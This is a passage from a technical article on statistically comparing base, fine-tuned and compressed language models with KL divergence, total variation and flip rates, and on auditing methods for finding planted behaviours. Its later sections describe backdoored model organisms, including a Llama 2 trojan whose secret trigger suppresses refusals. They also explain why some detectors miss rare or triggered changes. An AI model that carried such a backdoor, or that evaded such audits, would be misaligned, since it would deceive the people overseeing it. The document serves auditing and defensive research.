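Counting complete responses is hopeless. Two sets of long responses from the same model may have no response in common, in which case the counted total variation is 1. Price and colleagues work token by token instead. In each query, the evaluator supplies some preceding text and receives information about the next token. They proved that the following numbers of queries are enough to estimate the total variation between responses of n tokens to within ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

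| What a query returns | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² |
| Exact logits | n/ε² |
| Logits with a relative error of σ | (n + n²σ²)/ε² |

K is now the largest number of tokens with nonzero probability at any position. By these formulas, using samples takes about 10,000 times the resources of using logits for 500-token responses with K = 20. If K is the size of Qwen's whole vocabulary, the factor is 76 million.

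With logits, the evaluator knows each response's exact probability under both models, so the only error in the method described earlier comes from the limited number of responses. With 90% confidence, about 600 responses keep the error below 0.05, and about 15,000 keep it below 0.01. These figures do not depend on vocabulary size or response length, although longer responses take more queries to score.

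With samples, the evaluator must first estimate every token probability. A single sampled token gives a very crude estimate, with 1 for the token drawn and 0 for all the others. For a token of probability p, this estimate has variance p(1 − p). Dividing by p, to put the error in proportion to the token's probability, and summing over all K tokens gives K − 1. A sample is therefore like a set of logits with σ² = K − 1, and substituting this into the formula for noisy logits gives approximately the formula for samples. The errors also multiply along the response, so longer responses need more repetitions at each position.

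Price and colleagues proved that any method that uses only samples needs at least about nK/ε² queries in the worst case, again ignoring logarithms, so no such method can avoid the dependence on K. Their proof uses two models that nearly always produce the same filler token and differ only in what they produce about once per response, so most queries do not help distinguish them. It is not known whether the other factor of n is necessary.

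The K in these formulas counts only the tokens that the software can draw. If a service samples from the 20 most probable tokens, K is close to 20, whatever the size of the full vocabulary. Small numerical fluctuations can change which tokens make the list. In Price and colleagues' tests, repeated queries produced 3–10% more distinct tokens than the stated limit. Measurement with a small K needs far fewer samples, but only because the limit removes the tail. If the harmful token is not among the 20, the service cannot produce it, and no number of samples from that service will show what the model would do without the limit.

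Noisy logits cause an upward bias similar to that from counting, so a model compared with itself appears to differ until the evaluator averages repeated queries. This averaging can require only modestly more queries. In one of Price and colleagues' runs, the relative error was 0.019, for which the formula gives an 18% increase at 500 tokens.

Samples also did much worse than logits in their experiments. On an artificial pair of models with a known total variation of 0.388, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with samples as with logits. In a comparison of two programs serving the same Qwen model, logits gave a total variation of 0.586, while a simple estimate from samples was too low this time, at 0.16, even with 250,000 draws per response. Half of the responses contained a token with a probability below about 0.0008, and 500 draws at that position will often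 miss it for both programs. Their basic estimator counts a response as showing no difference if its estimated probability is zero for both programs, which probably explains much of the underestimate.

### Estimating KL for whole responses

The simplest way to estimate KL(tuned||base) for whole responses is the Monte Carlo method. The evaluator samples responses from the tuned model, computes the log-probability ratio of each complete response, and averages these ratios. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated runs, and its formula does not include vocabulary size. However, it can have high variance. After "Put your savings in", the true KL is 0.83, but a single draw from the tuned model gives −0.69, −0.41 or 2.30, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An average over a few draws can be negative, although KL cannot.

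Two common alternatives avoid negative values. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* tests half the squared log-probability ratio, which is biased but has a smaller error than the plain log ratio when samples are few. Its error is larger when samples are plentiful. The AI researcher John Schulman proposed adding the inverse probability ratio minus one to each term. The addition averages zero in theory, but it can be very large when the tuned model produces something that was much more likely under the base model. In the lost refusal example, "Sorry" would add about 50,000 to a single term but would come up only once in a million draws. Nearly every practical estimate would omit it, and the rare one that included it would be far too high.

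The better solution is the position-by-position calculation by Amini and colleagues described earlier. It is a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which means it replaces a random quantity with its exact average given what is already known, in this case the preceding tokens. In the savings example it gives 0.83 every time. The estimate can never be negative, and it requires little extra computation because the model has already computed the logits to sample.

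Amini and colleagues tested the Rao-Blackwellized estimator on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. They used the opening words of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each. The Monte Carlo and Rao-Blackwellized estimates both averaged 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for Monte Carlo and 0.11 for the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which therefore needs roughly half as many responses for the same precision. Schulman's version gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues also used the Rao-Blackwellized estimator to control KL during training. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% came from runs that used it.

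Their paper also states a theorem that the new estimator never has a higher variance than Monte Carlo. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) disproved this in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* with a two-token example. The tuned model writes "ax" or "bx", each with probability ½. The base model gives each of them ¼ and gives "bz" the remaining ½. Every response from the tuned model is twice as likely as under the base model, so Monte Carlo gives ln 2, or 0.69, every time. The new estimator gives 0.14 when the response starts with "a" and 1.24 when it starts with "b". The average is still 0.69, but the estimate now varies. In Monte Carlo, the low ratio for "b" offsets the high ratio for the "x" after it. The new estimator averages over the vocabulary at each position, so the two no longer offset each other.

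This matters little in practice. Re and colleagues compared eight sets of responses from models before and after further training, and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator reduced the overall variance in all of them. With responses of up to 256 tokens, the reduction was 14% for the GPT-2 film reviewer and 23% for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Between consecutive rounds of training of a Gemma model, the reduction was 89–94%, equivalent to 9 to 17 times as many responses. The reduction is largest when the two models are similar, which is also when an auditor most needs precision.

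Monte Carlo had the lower variance on only 63 of the 4,096 prompts, all from the Tülu 3 comparison. For such cases, Re and colleagues fit a weighted combination of the two estimators. On those 63 prompts, the combination lowered the median variance from 13% above Monte Carlo's to 3% below it.

### Text that sampling never reaches

Summing over the vocabulary covers every possible next token, but only after the text that the evaluator sampled. Suppose that both models write a certain phrase in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and that the tuned model continues it completely differently, adding 20 nats of KL each time. The phrase contributes 0.002 nats to the true average per response. In a test with 1,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that the phrase never appears, which makes its estimated contribution zero. If it appears once, the estimate is 0.02 nats, ten times too high. The estimator is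 unbiased, but a single test will probably miss this change.

Sampling more responses does not help detect a backdoor if its trigger is missing from the prompts. To prove that the n/ε² bound for logits cannot be improved, Price and colleagues use two models that agree at every position except possibly the last, so even with exact logits, an evaluator cannot tell whether they differ until it has followed the text to the end.

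An evaluator who suspects that behaviour changes after a particular phrase can place it in the reference text and compare the models' next-token probabilities. The result covers only what follows the phrase, so the evaluator must multiply it by the phrase's probability to get its contribution to the whole-response KL. Importance sampling also helps, by drawing rare text more often and correcting for this afterwards.

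### When only the top log-probabilities are available

Renormalising a short list of log-probabilities is correct if the service samples only from the listed tokens, as in Price and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, it discards the probability of all other tokens.

The listed probabilities still limit the possible values of total variation. Suppose a service returns the top two tokens after "Put your savings in". The base model gives "a" 0.50 and "the" 0.30, while the tuned model gives "crypto" 0.50 and "a" 0.25. The base model has 0.20 left for all other tokens, so it can give "crypto" at most 0.20. Similar limits on the other tokens mean that total variation must lie between 0.30 and 0.75. The true value is 0.45.

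When both services return the same tokens, the calculation is simpler. The evaluator puts each model's missing probability into a single bucket and computes the total variation, which is the lower limit. Adding the smaller of the two buckets gives the upper limit. If each list covers 99% of the probability, the limits are 0.01 apart. This gap is small enough to measure the synonym swap at 0.20, but too wide to measure the harmful token at 0.001, which is a tenth of the gap.

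The same bucket calculation gives a lower limit for KL, but there is no upper limit. The bucket could contain a token that one model gives almost no probability, so the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that token could be arbitrarily large. An evaluator can get a definite number by filling in the missing probabilities, but only by assuming how the unlisted tokens changed. For instance, if the evaluator divides the missing 1% equally among the unlisted tokens of both models, the harmful token will appear unchanged.

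### What zero occurrences can rule out

A model may still produce harmful responses even if an evaluator reads 1,000 responses and finds none. If the true probability of a harmful response is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 responses the limit is 0.3%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 at the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 3 million responses with no harmful ones.

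Finding no harmful outputs from either model is also very weak evidence about the change between them. If 1,000 responses from each model contain none, the tuned model's rate of harmful outputs could still be 1 in 1,000 and the base model's 1 in 1,000,000.

In a larger example, Re and colleagues sampled 4 million texts from GPT-2 and looked for 7,647 short sequences of English words. No sequence of seven or more tokens appeared, so the rule of three shows only that each occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1.3 million texts. They estimated the frequency of every one of them from just 4,000 texts by computing, at each position, the probability that the model would go on to write the whole sequence. But this method requires the model's logits and the exact wording of each sequence.

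### Intervals for dependent tokens

In the rule of three, n is the number of independent observations, and tokens in the same response are not independent. A response that starts with a refusal will probably continue as one, so its 500 tokens are closer to one piece of evidence than to 500. If the values at any two positions in a response have a correlation of only 0.02, the variance of the overall average is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, times what it would be if the tokens were independent. An interval that ignores this correlation is too narrow by a factor of about 3.3.

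The remedy is to compute one number per response, such as its total KL, and estimate the uncertainty from how much that number varies between responses. Responses to the same prompt also depend on each other, so the evaluator should average them first and treat each prompt as one observation. With at least a few dozen prompts, an approximate 95% interval is the mean of the prompt averages plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the prompt averages divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

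The bootstrap also produces an interval, but without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as there are in the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Re and colleagues use a version of this for their training experiments, keeping all the responses to a prompt together. Drawing more responses per prompt narrows the interval only up to a point, because the differences between prompts remain.

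A bootstrap interval doesn't correct a biased estimate, so an interval around a total variation estimated from counts will be centred on the wrong value. The bootstrap also fails when the sample contains no rare events. If all 1,000 sampled responses are harmless, every resample will be harmless too, and the interval will run from zero to zero. In that case, the rule of three gives a sensible upper limit of 3/n, where n is the number of prompts if responses to the same prompt are likely to be similar. For 200 prompts with 50 responses each, the cautious limit on the share of prompts that produce the behaviour within 50 responses is 1.5%. Treating all 10,000 responses as independent would give a limit of 0.03% per response.

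## Controlled experiments: which measure tracks changed token choices in compressed models

Invented distributions can show what a measure can miss, but finding out how the measures behave on real models requires altering a model by a known amount and counting what changes. Compression is a convenient way to do this. Developers usually compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values (sixteen in a 4-bit copy), or by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. A researcher can choose the amount of damage and make hundreds of copies without any training. Each copy is also supposed to behave exactly like the original, so nobody has to decide which changes were intended.

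Under teacher forcing, the flip rate counts the positions where the most probable token has changed. The flip studies below all average KL under the original model, which corresponds to KL(base||tuned). None tests KL(tuned||base), although the two are nearly equal for small changes.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

For years, developers mostly judged compressed models by their accuracy on standard question sets, which can stay nearly the same even when individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that six quantization methods left accuracy within about 2% of the original on seven tasks, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) found that 8-bit rounding, which many people treat as harmless, changed 5.0% of the answers of a very small Qwen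 model, while accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%.

Dutta and colleagues use the gap in probability between the two leading answers to explain why the gains and losses cancel, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. For the largest Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances change answers more easily when the gap is narrow, and one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers but 13.2% of the wrong ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became right to offset the losses. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of the decisions of a model used as a judge but moved accuracy by 0.07 points.

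Dutta and colleagues proposed reporting flips and KL alongside accuracy. On MMLU, flips and KL had a rank correlation of 0.981, where 1 would mean they ranked the compressed models in the same order.

That correlation doesn't show how many flips a given divergence implies. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) measured total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence in 120 runs. In one of their results, a 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.2 points of accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning and changed 4.84% of its outcomes, but total variation was 0.560, more than eleven times the share of changed outcomes. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary for the next token after the prompt, while the outcomes depended on which complete answer the model rated as more probable. A lot of probability can move between tokens that don't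 affect that choice.

### The flip rate and total variation

Felicio measured both at the same positions, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies were altered in nine ways: three methods of rounding the weights, rounding the stored results for earlier tokens, three methods of pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. The text came from five corpora, including maths word problems, exam questions and Wikipedia.

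The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The average total variation can therefore be read directly as an approximate flip rate, so a value of 0.04 means that roughly 4% of the leading tokens have changed.

To convert average KL into the share of tokens that changed, one has to take its square root and multiply by a factor that depends on the model and the text. This factor ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, so an average KL of 0.01 nats could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens had changed.

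Felicio also tested Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H = √( ½ Σ ( √p(v) − √q(v) )² )

The table shows how much the number of flips per unit of each measure varied between combinations of model and corpus.

| Measure | Largest conversion factor divided by smallest |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.33 |
| Hellinger distance | 1.54 |
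| Square root of Jensen-Shannon | 3.6 |
| Square root of KL | 4.0 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence does hardly any better than KL. Its symmetry and its upper limit do not help here.

Someone who uses the measure to choose between two compressed models needs to know how often it will lead them to the wrong one. To estimate this, Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence.

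| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same corpus | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different corpora | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and corpora | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL works well for ranking within one experiment, but comparing KL values from different reports is unreliable.

### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

Suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and compression narrows the gap between their logits by 0.1. Total variation is then 0.024 and KL is 0.0012. If the gap narrows by 0.2 instead, total variation doubles to 0.049, but KL quadruples to 0.0049. KL has its minimum, zero, when the distributions are identical, so for small shifts it grows with the square of the shift.

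Neither shift changes the leading token here, because the initial logit gap was 0.41. But a text has thousands of positions with gaps of all sizes. Doubling the typical shift doubles the range of gaps it can overturn, so the leading token flips at about twice as many positions. The number of flips is therefore roughly proportional to the shift. Since KL is proportional to the square of the shift, the number of flips is roughly proportional to the square root of KL.

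The same reasoning explains why total variation converts to flips at a rate near one. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, the gaps between them are spread evenly, and each gap shifts by a small amount δ. A flip requires a gap smaller than δ and a shift towards the trailing token. About half of the shifts go that way, so the flip rate is δ/2 times the density of gaps. The total variation at a position is p(1 − p)δ, where p is the leading token's probability. Summed over all gap sizes, this is also δ/2 times the density.

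Real text differs from this picture in two ways. Large gaps are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio. In Felicio's data the two effects largely cancelled.

Because of the square-root relationship, a large reduction in KL comes with a proportionally smaller reduction in the flip rate. Some Gemma models had extra training to prepare them for 4-bit rounding. This training cut KL to between 0.29 and 0.57 times its value under ordinary rounding, but cut the flip rate only to between 0.55 and 0.77 times.

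The relation between KL and changed tokens holds up to about 0.25 nats per token. Above that, KL increasingly underestimates how many tokens change, until at 2 bits per weight nearly all of them do.

### Why the same KL means more flips on one text than another

The flip rate, the share of positions where compression changes the chosen token, tracks the average of the square root of each position's KL. Reports give the average KL over all positions, so a reader who wants the flip rate takes the square root of that average, which is a different number.

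Suppose one 100-token text has a KL of 0.01 nats at every position, while another has a KL of 0.1 at ten positions and zero at the rest. Both average 0.01, and the square root of that average is 0.1. But the average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first text and 0.032 for the second. In Felicio's data, the share of positions with flips is typically about half the average square root, so the first text would have flips at 5% of its positions and the second at 1.6%.

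The ratio between the two kinds of average measures how evenly the divergence is spread:

J = average of √KLₜ / √( average of KLₜ )

J equals 1 when every position has the same KL and falls as the divergence concentrates on fewer positions. J was 0.38 on the maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and only a few are uncertain, and 0.75 on Wikipedia text. Differences in J accounted for 70% of the variation in KL's conversion factor.

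Jensen-Shannon divergence also grows with the square of a small shift, so averaging distorts it in the same way. Total variation grows in proportion to the shift at each position, and the Hellinger distance already includes a square root, so neither has this problem. An evaluator who has kept the KL for each position can fix the distortion by taking square roots before averaging, but the published average alone is not enough to do this.

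### Predictions that failed on code

Patterns found after looking at 802 results deserve some suspicion. Felicio therefore registered five predictions before the test data existed, then tested them on Python code written by eight of the 19 models.

| Prediction for code | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Median flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
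| Total variation per unit of √KL, averaged by position, lies between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| J predicts KL's conversion factor to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of compression lies within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The prediction about total variation had a generous tolerance, but the medians were between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction was too strict, since only 38% of the original combinations would have passed it, but the misses were still large, at up to 43%. Two pruning methods that remove half of the weights spread their divergence more evenly over the code than the other methods, so KL underestimated their flips. KL can therefore be misleading even within one model and one corpus if the methods distribute their divergence differently over the text. When Felicio redid the comparison with total variation, the typical deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7%, though this test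 was not registered.

A second registered test used three new models and included compressed versions that people run in practice. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 in 37 of 38 cases. On code, it fell below the registered range for two models, to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and, only slightly below the range, to 0.987 for Granite. When Felicio used one corpus to predict flips on another, the median error was 10–16% with total variation and 34–53% with KL.

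Speculative decoding provides another test, in working software. A small model drafts several tokens, and a larger one keeps those it would have chosen itself. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1–2.4%, compared with KL's 2.5–5.1% on maths and 18–22% on code.

These comparisons matter mainly for interpreting results that other people report. An evaluator who can run both models on the relevant prompts should count the changed token choices directly, as Felicio recommends, because this takes no more work than computing a divergence.

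### The number of changes and their direction

None of these measures shows whether a changed token makes the answer better or worse. Felicio compared two ways of pruning a Gemma model at the same KL, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 33.3 points with one method and rose by 4.8 points with the other.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They compared KL with scores on coding, maths and other tasks for 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model and 41 of a Mistral coding model. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Mistral). But badly damaged versions produced most of that correlation. Among the versions closest to the original, which are the ones people choose between, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen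 and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Mistral.

This is partly because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the "close" group where the correlation stopped being significant. Within the same group of Qwen versions, though, KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of task outcomes that differed from the original's. KL therefore measured the amount of change very well, even though that amount no longer predicted quality. Thirteen other variants did no better, including the median, the 99th percentile and the share of unchanged leading tokens.

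*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Because the study compared refusals with quality scores rather than divergences, it is only indirect evidence against divergences.

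In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that a 4-bit copy of a small Llama model complied with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya also built copies whose errors were the same size in each row of weights but followed a shuffled or random pattern. Their compliance differed from the original's by up to about 7 points in either direction, with an average change of −1.1. When Kaya halved the real quantization error, the log-likelihood of the original's own replies fell by only 0.005 nats per token, but compliance was still down by 5.8 points. In a Qwen model, the 4-bit format that reduced likelihood most had no detectable effect on how often the model continued a harmful reply that someone else had started, while one that reduced it less raised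 that rate by 6.2 points.

The studies disagree about how compression tends to affect refusals. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusals survive compression while bias in open-ended answers gets worse. It attributes this to wide margins, meaning that refusal is so much more likely than compliance that only a large change would reverse the outcome. Kadadekar's results show that such margins cannot be assumed. Kaya's reading is the safest: each compressed copy needs its own behavioural test.

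This and Felicio's finding that compression shifts the leading tokens much as random noise would can both be true, although they seem at odds. Noise is a good model for how many near-ties between tokens are overturned across a text, but that total may not reveal a small, consistent shift in the first words of a refusal.

### Whether fine-tuning follows the same pattern

Fine-tuning may change a model's predictions about as much as compression does. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte of text for 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, against 0.44 for 8-bit and 0.49 for 4-bit quantization. The absolute figures are hard to trust because, at around four bytes per token, their 8-bit value is more than a thousand times Felicio's. This is probably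 in part because they infer KL from how much log-likelihood differences vary between texts, an approximation meant for similar models. But if the relative sizes are even roughly right, an average KL could not distinguish a fine-tuned model from a compressed one.

Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the results apply to it. The argument about averaging still applies, because it is arithmetic and holds for any two models. An alarm threshold for average KL set on chat prompts can't be assumed to mean the same thing on code. The problem may be worse after reinforcement learning, which seems to concentrate its changes on few positions, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also finds.

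The one-to-one conversion from total variation is much less reliable, because it assumes that shifts behave like noise and push towards the runner-up about half the time. If fine-tuning always pushed towards the runner-up, the two-token calculation above would give two flips per unit of total variation. If fine-tuning only made the model more confident, there would be no flips. For example, changing the probabilities of three tokens from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08 gives a total variation of 0.30, but the same token stays on top.

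Compression can produce the second kind of failure. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) studied a small model that picks one of several named options. Rounding its weights gave 0.92 flips per unit of total variation on familiar kinds of question, close to Felicio's figure, but deleting layers gave 0.07. Deleting seven layers cut the model's average confidence from 92% to 35%, but it still mostly chose the same options. On unfamiliar questions, where the model was often nearly undecided, rounding gave 1.83.

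Felicio proved that the leading token at a position can change only if total variation there is at least half the gap in probability between the top two tokens. The theorem holds for any pair of distributions, so it covers fine-tuning as well as compression. But the upper limit it sets on the flip rate is loose, and the compressed models' flip rates were typically 16% of that limit.

For safety, the bigger problem is that the flip rate doesn't count changes that leave the most likely token the same. It therefore misses the harmful token from the earlier example and can also miss the lost refusal.

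## Controlled experiments: finding behaviours planted by fine-tuning

Compression isn't meant to change any particular behaviour, so the experiments on compressed models could only test how well a divergence counts changed tokens. To test whether a method can find a particular behaviour, researchers plant one by fine-tuning a model on examples, such as reckless financial advice or false facts about baking, and confirm that the model has learned them. They call the resulting model a model organism, after the laboratory animals used in biology. They then apply the method to the base and tuned models without revealing what the training was about, and a grader who knows what was planted scores the result. The main advantage of this design is that it shows when a method has missed a behaviour.

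### Ranking positions by KL divergence

A rare change can vanish in an average, so an evaluator may prefer to look only at the positions where the two models disagree most. Kempf and colleagues tried this. They had one model respond to ordinary user prompts, ran both models over the responses, and gave each position a score:

score = KLₜ / ( H₁ + H₂ )

KLₜ is the KL divergence at position t, approximated from the top 20 log-probabilities. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions. Entropy, −Σ p(v) ln p(v), is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. At the highest-scoring positions, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model and asked a language model to describe how the two sets differed.

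The score located real disagreements, but most were about formatting. At one position, one model opened a formula with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the other used a single dollar sign in all 20. At another, one model used heading marks where the other used bold type.

Dividing by entropy favours this kind of result. Suppose one model gives "$$" a probability of 0.99 and "$" 0.01, and the other does the reverse. The KL is 4.5 nats, about five times the 0.83 in the "crypto" example. Both models are also nearly certain, so their entropies add up to only 0.11, against 2.35 in the "crypto" example. The resulting scores are 40 and 0.35, so the formatting change scores over 100 times higher. Kempf and colleagues chose the division to avoid positions where both models are merely unsure, but models are often unsure what to advise, so the division can also lower the scores of changes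 in advice.

They suggest that token-level methods may inherently struggle to reveal broader behaviour. Their evidence for this is weak, because all the examples they print compare two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where there was no planted behaviour for the methods to miss. Most of the change may have been in formatting. Their text-based methods also found mainly formatting and style differences for this pair, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

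### Comparing the responses themselves

These text-based methods need no probabilities. Kempf and colleagues collected one response from each model to each of 1,000 user prompts and compared the responses in two ways. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, software groups similar differences into clusters, and a language model describes each cluster in a sentence. The method keeps a cluster only if one of the two models being compared accounts for at least 65% of its differences. The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. This method feeds all the responses to a separate "reader" model and picks out the features that are active more often for one model's responses than for the other's.

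A judge model then tested each description on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model it was supposed to fit. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the clustering method produced a description of harmful advice that applied on 3.4% of prompts. The judge picked the tuned model on all 17 of those prompts, which had a 1 in 131,072 chance of happening by guessing. The autoencoder method produced a looser description, of advice that is potentially harmful or goes against common practice. It applied on 17.2% of prompts, and the judge picked the right model on 96.5% of those.

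Clustering can pick up such an infrequent behaviour by separating it from larger changes, such as the shift towards short answers. Still, 3.4% is a high rate compared with that of the harmful token in the mathematical examples. If a behaviour had appeared in 1 response in 1,000, the software would have had about one example of it, which is not enough for a cluster.

Both methods missed the other planted behaviour, the Gemma model's assumption that the user is a woman. They instead found shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later repeated their check with 513 prompts, chosen from almost 20,000 as the most likely to bring out the assumption. The tuned model still did not assume a female user significantly more often than the base model. The judge was also unreliable on this point. It classified one travel tip containing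 "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another with the same phrase.

### The failed trojan check

A trojan, or backdoor, is harder to find because the behaviour appears only after a trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether KL divergence could reveal a trojan in a version of Llama 2 from the first token of the reply. Other researchers had trained this model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase.

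This test used only the tuned model, not the base model, and compared how it replied to three sets of prompts: benign requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. For each pair of sets, Zhong and Raghunathan repeatedly sampled prompts, computed the KL divergence between the first-token distributions, and took the median of 1,000 values.

KL did not make the prompts with the trigger stand out. They looked much more like the benign prompts than the ordinary harmful ones did. The model usually opened its replies to ordinary harmful requests with "Sorry", but often began its replies to both benign and triggered requests with "Sure". The first token shows whether the model is refusing, and the trojan is designed to stop it from refusing. The largest divergence therefore came from the ordinary harmful prompts, which the model had been safety-trained to refuse.

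Comparing with the base model may not solve this. In a separate test, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They flagged any prompt with a larger shift than 98% of ordinary prompts. For the same trojan, this flagged 20% of the harmful prompts with the trigger and 70% of those without it. The base model, the original Llama 2, had no safety training, so refusing was as new a behaviour as the trojan. KL(tuned||base) on the first token would probably have the same problem. A better base would be a model that had already learned to refuse, but an auditor may not have one.

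The method that Zhong and Raghunathan recommend finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags prompts that produce unusual activity along any of them. It caught 93–100% of triggered responses across nine kinds of backdoor and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of benign prompts. But it is a monitor, so it detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, which may be after the model is deployed.

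### Diff Mining

An auditor who does not know what to look for could also check whether the planted behaviour leaks into unrelated text. A model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a little more probability everywhere, even in the middle of an article about tax. Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues developed, looks for such leaks:

1. Take about 1,000 web pages and keep the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
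2. Run both models over this text. At every position, subtract the base model's logit from the tuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. At each position, list the K tokens whose logits rose the most. K is usually 100.
4. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears on.
5. Read the K tokens with the highest counts.

For one model trained on false baking advice, such as using butter straight from the freezer, "Technique" ranked first and appeared on 20% of the lists. "Professional" and "Frozen" also ranked near the top. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary the size of Qwen's would appear on only 0.07% of the lists.

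An optional step separates several planted topics. The auditor puts the logit increases into a table with one row per position and one column per token, and sets everything outside the top K to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones. One describes each topic as a weighted list of tokens, and the other gives the strength of each topic at each position. Tokens whose logits tend to rise together end up in the same topic. Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about both baking and programming comments. One topic was clearly about baking and one mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had capitalised headings. The other two contained miscellaneous words and word endings.

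### Why the list shows tokens that KL hides

The logit difference for a token equals its log-probability ratio plus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so ranking by either gives the same list. Kocher and colleagues note that the method also works with log-probabilities. Importantly, neither ranking weights the change by the token's probability, whereas KL and total variation in effect do.

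In one fine-tuned Qwen model, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. An increase of this size multiplies a rare token's probability by about 19 if the other logits don't change. If "cake" had a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 at a position in an unrelated article, it would rise to 19 in 1,000,000 and add about 0.00004 nats to KL(tuned||base), some 2,000 times less than the synonym swap. Over all 30,000 positions, it would add only as much as 14 synonym swaps. Diff Mining's counts don't depend on the size of the base probability, and a token whose logit rises everywhere can be counted at any of the 30,000 positions.

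Ranking by ratio also picks out the junk tokens described earlier, but counting the positions where each token rises removes those that jump at only a few. Kocher and colleagues found that taking the mean or median logit difference for each token gave noisy or empty results, while counting how often each token's logit rose worked well. This suggests that how consistently a token rises is more informative than how far it rises.

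Because Diff Mining relies on consistency, it cannot be expected to find a behaviour confined to a few contexts. With K = 100 and Qwen's vocabulary, an average token would be on about 20 of the 30,000 lists by chance alone. A harmful token that rose enough to be listed at only one position in ten thousand would be on three. If a backdoor has no effect on ordinary text, the counts will not show it, however large the change after the trigger.

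### Diluted training data and hidden biases

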